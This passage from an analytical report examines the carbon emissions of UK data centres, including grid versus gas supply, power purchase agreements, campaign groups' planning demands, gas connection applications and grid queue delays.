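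A similar calculation with NESO's forecast shows how much emissions depend on how the electricity is generated. NESO expects data centres to use 23.5 TWh in 2036. Generating that electricity would emit about 1.2 MtCO2 if the grid then emitted 50 grams of CO2 per kWh, or 9.4 MtCO2 if gas power stations supplied all of it, at Gabbatiss's figure of 0.4 MtCO2 per TWh.

### New clean supply and the hour of use

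An average for the whole grid can hide the effect of adding a data centre. Existing wind farms already sell all the power they can on most days, so if no more are built, a gas power station has to meet the extra demand on those days. If the data centre's custom leads to a wind farm that would not otherwise be built, the net effect on gas use and emissions over a year can be close to zero.

Emissions also depend on when and where a data centre draws power. A data centre drawing 100 MW on a still January evening might cause a gas power station to emit 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide in an hour. The same draw on a windy night could add almost nothing if the site is in Scotland, where NESO often has to pay wind farms to turn down because the lines to England are full. NESO told MPs that placing data centres where they ease such bottlenecks would reduce gas use, emissions and costs, but it expects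 at most 20% of future data centre demand could go to Scotland, even with strong incentives. Cutting demand at peak times would also help, though mostly by avoiding a few hours of high emissions.

Data centre operators often sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from a particular generator. Gabbatiss quotes techUK's Katie Davies saying these unlock "extra carbon-free capacity that might not otherwise come online". That is a good argument when the contract finances a new wind farm, but a contract with an existing one mainly changes who can call their electricity clean. An operator that buys enough wind power to match its annual use will still rely on other power stations when the wind drops.

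### The campaign groups' letter and the replies

Six campaign groups tried to close that gap with a letter to the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on 5 February 2026, eight days before Ofgem published its 50 GW figure. Foxglove's *Data centres National Policy Statement and environmental impact* (2026) was also signed by Friends of the Earth, Global Action Plan, Global Justice Now, the Green Web Foundation and Opportunity Green. The groups pointed to planned sites of 1 GW each in Lincolnshire and Northumberland and asked for three things in the government's planning policy for data centres:

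- a way to assess the combined effect of all new data centres on carbon budgets and local water;
- a full environmental impact assessment for each site, including emissions from construction and power;
- proof that the site will not increase the UK's emissions or worsen local water scarcity.

To meet the last condition, a developer would have to build or fund enough new renewable generation and storage to supply the site in every hour of the year. This would cover the site's demand on the still January evening, but it would be very hard to do, because a 1 GW site would need 120 GWh of storage to run through five days without wind or sun. The groups also excluded nuclear power, which could supply a site continuously with far less storage.

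Ministers have mostly responded to such concerns in public by talking about process. When a peer asked in the House of Lords whether the surge in applications put carbon budgets at risk, the energy minister Lord Whitehead pointed to the planned connection reforms (Parallel Parliament, *Energy*, 2026). A government spokesperson told Carbon Brief that AI Growth Zones support building in areas with access to clean power. Claire Coutinho, the Conservative shadow energy secretary, argued instead that keeping data centres out of Britain would not help the climate and would make the country poorer. She is right that a data centre refused in Britain may open elsewhere, but the effect on global emissions depends on how clean the other country's electricity is.

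### Data centres that turn to gas

Some developers are seeking gas connections rather than waiting for the electricity grid. In its June 2026 update, Ofgem reported an increase in applications to connect to the gas network, which it understood to be "principally driven by data centres aiming to achieve earlier operation". Data from the gas networks suggested around 117 active cases, ranging from enquiries to formal applications. Ofgem did not say how many were at each stage.

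Figures from Future Energy Networks, the gas networks' trade body, suggest that most plans to connect data centres to the gas network are at an early stage. It counted 113 enquiries from data centre developers over 2024 and 2025, about three times as many in 2025 as in 2024. New Power's *Gas networks claim data centre connection inquiries tripled in 2025* notes that some were speculative and that several could relate to the same connection. The networks were processing 46 applications and had secured seven.

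Gas appeals to developers because it is faster to connect. A new gas connection typically takes six to 24 months, while an electricity grid connection can take up to 15 years, according to Transport and Energy's *Data centre gas connections enquiries rise* (2026). Developers can generate electricity from the gas on site, using engines, turbines or fuel cells, and switch to the grid later. BCG gives the example of West Sleekburn in Northumberland, where developers propose 90 MW of gas fuel cells as a temporary supply for about 50 MW of computing equipment.

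The seven secured connections alone could take 15.4 TWh of gas, presumably per year, since the trade body compares this with the heating of 1.3 million homes. Generators that turn 40% to 50% of the gas's energy into electricity would produce 6.2 to 7.7 TWh, more than the 4.5 TWh that data centres took from the grid in 2024. Burning the gas would emit roughly 2.5 to 3.1 MtCO2 a year. The real total will be lower if some of the connections are only for backup or if developers do not build the sites.

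Gas power meant to be temporary may also be used for longer than planned. Matikainen and Chanda put the life of a new gas power station at about 25 years, and an owner that has paid for one has a reason to keep using it. On-site power also weakens the case that data centres will lower household bills, because a site pays no network charges on electricity it makes and uses itself.

Whether this gas counts against the 95% target seems to depend on the equipment. *Pipe dream* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) quotes the energy department's method, which counts "power plants, non-CHP autogeneration, and microgeneration". Autogeneration is electricity that a business makes for itself, and CHP is combined heat and power, in which the operator also uses the heat. A plain gas engine at a data centre would therefore count, but a gas-fired CHP plant generally would not, unless it belonged to a major power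 producer. A data centre that used its engines' heat to drive cooling equipment might be classed as CHP, so the country could report a cleaner electricity supply than it had. The emissions would still count towards the national carbon budget.

### Delay caused by the queue itself

The estimates so far do not apply to projects that never open, which cause harm by holding grid capacity. Ofgem says they delay viable projects, but the size of the delay is not well established. New lines and power stations also take years to build, so a factory that waits eight years for a connection may be waiting for a substation it would have needed anyway.

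The best-documented British case is west London, where the Greater London Authority warned in 2022 of long waits for power, which affected housing. The warning came more than two years before the surge in the queue, so the projects that joined in 2025 cannot have caused those waits. Some of the data centres involved, in Hillingdon, were already open and slowly filling, so not all were speculative. Real data centres that reserve power before they need it can therefore delay housing, and Ofgem's fee would do little to prevent that.

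There is less evidence about other users. Matikainen and Chanda say that competition for connections can crowd out electric vehicle charging and factories that want to switch from gas to electricity, but they do not identify any British projects that this has delayed. Measuring the effect would require knowing which projects share a substation, which are ready to build, and what connection dates they would get if the others left. NESO and the network companies hold most of that information. The register of demand connections that NESO is considering would be a natural place to publish it.
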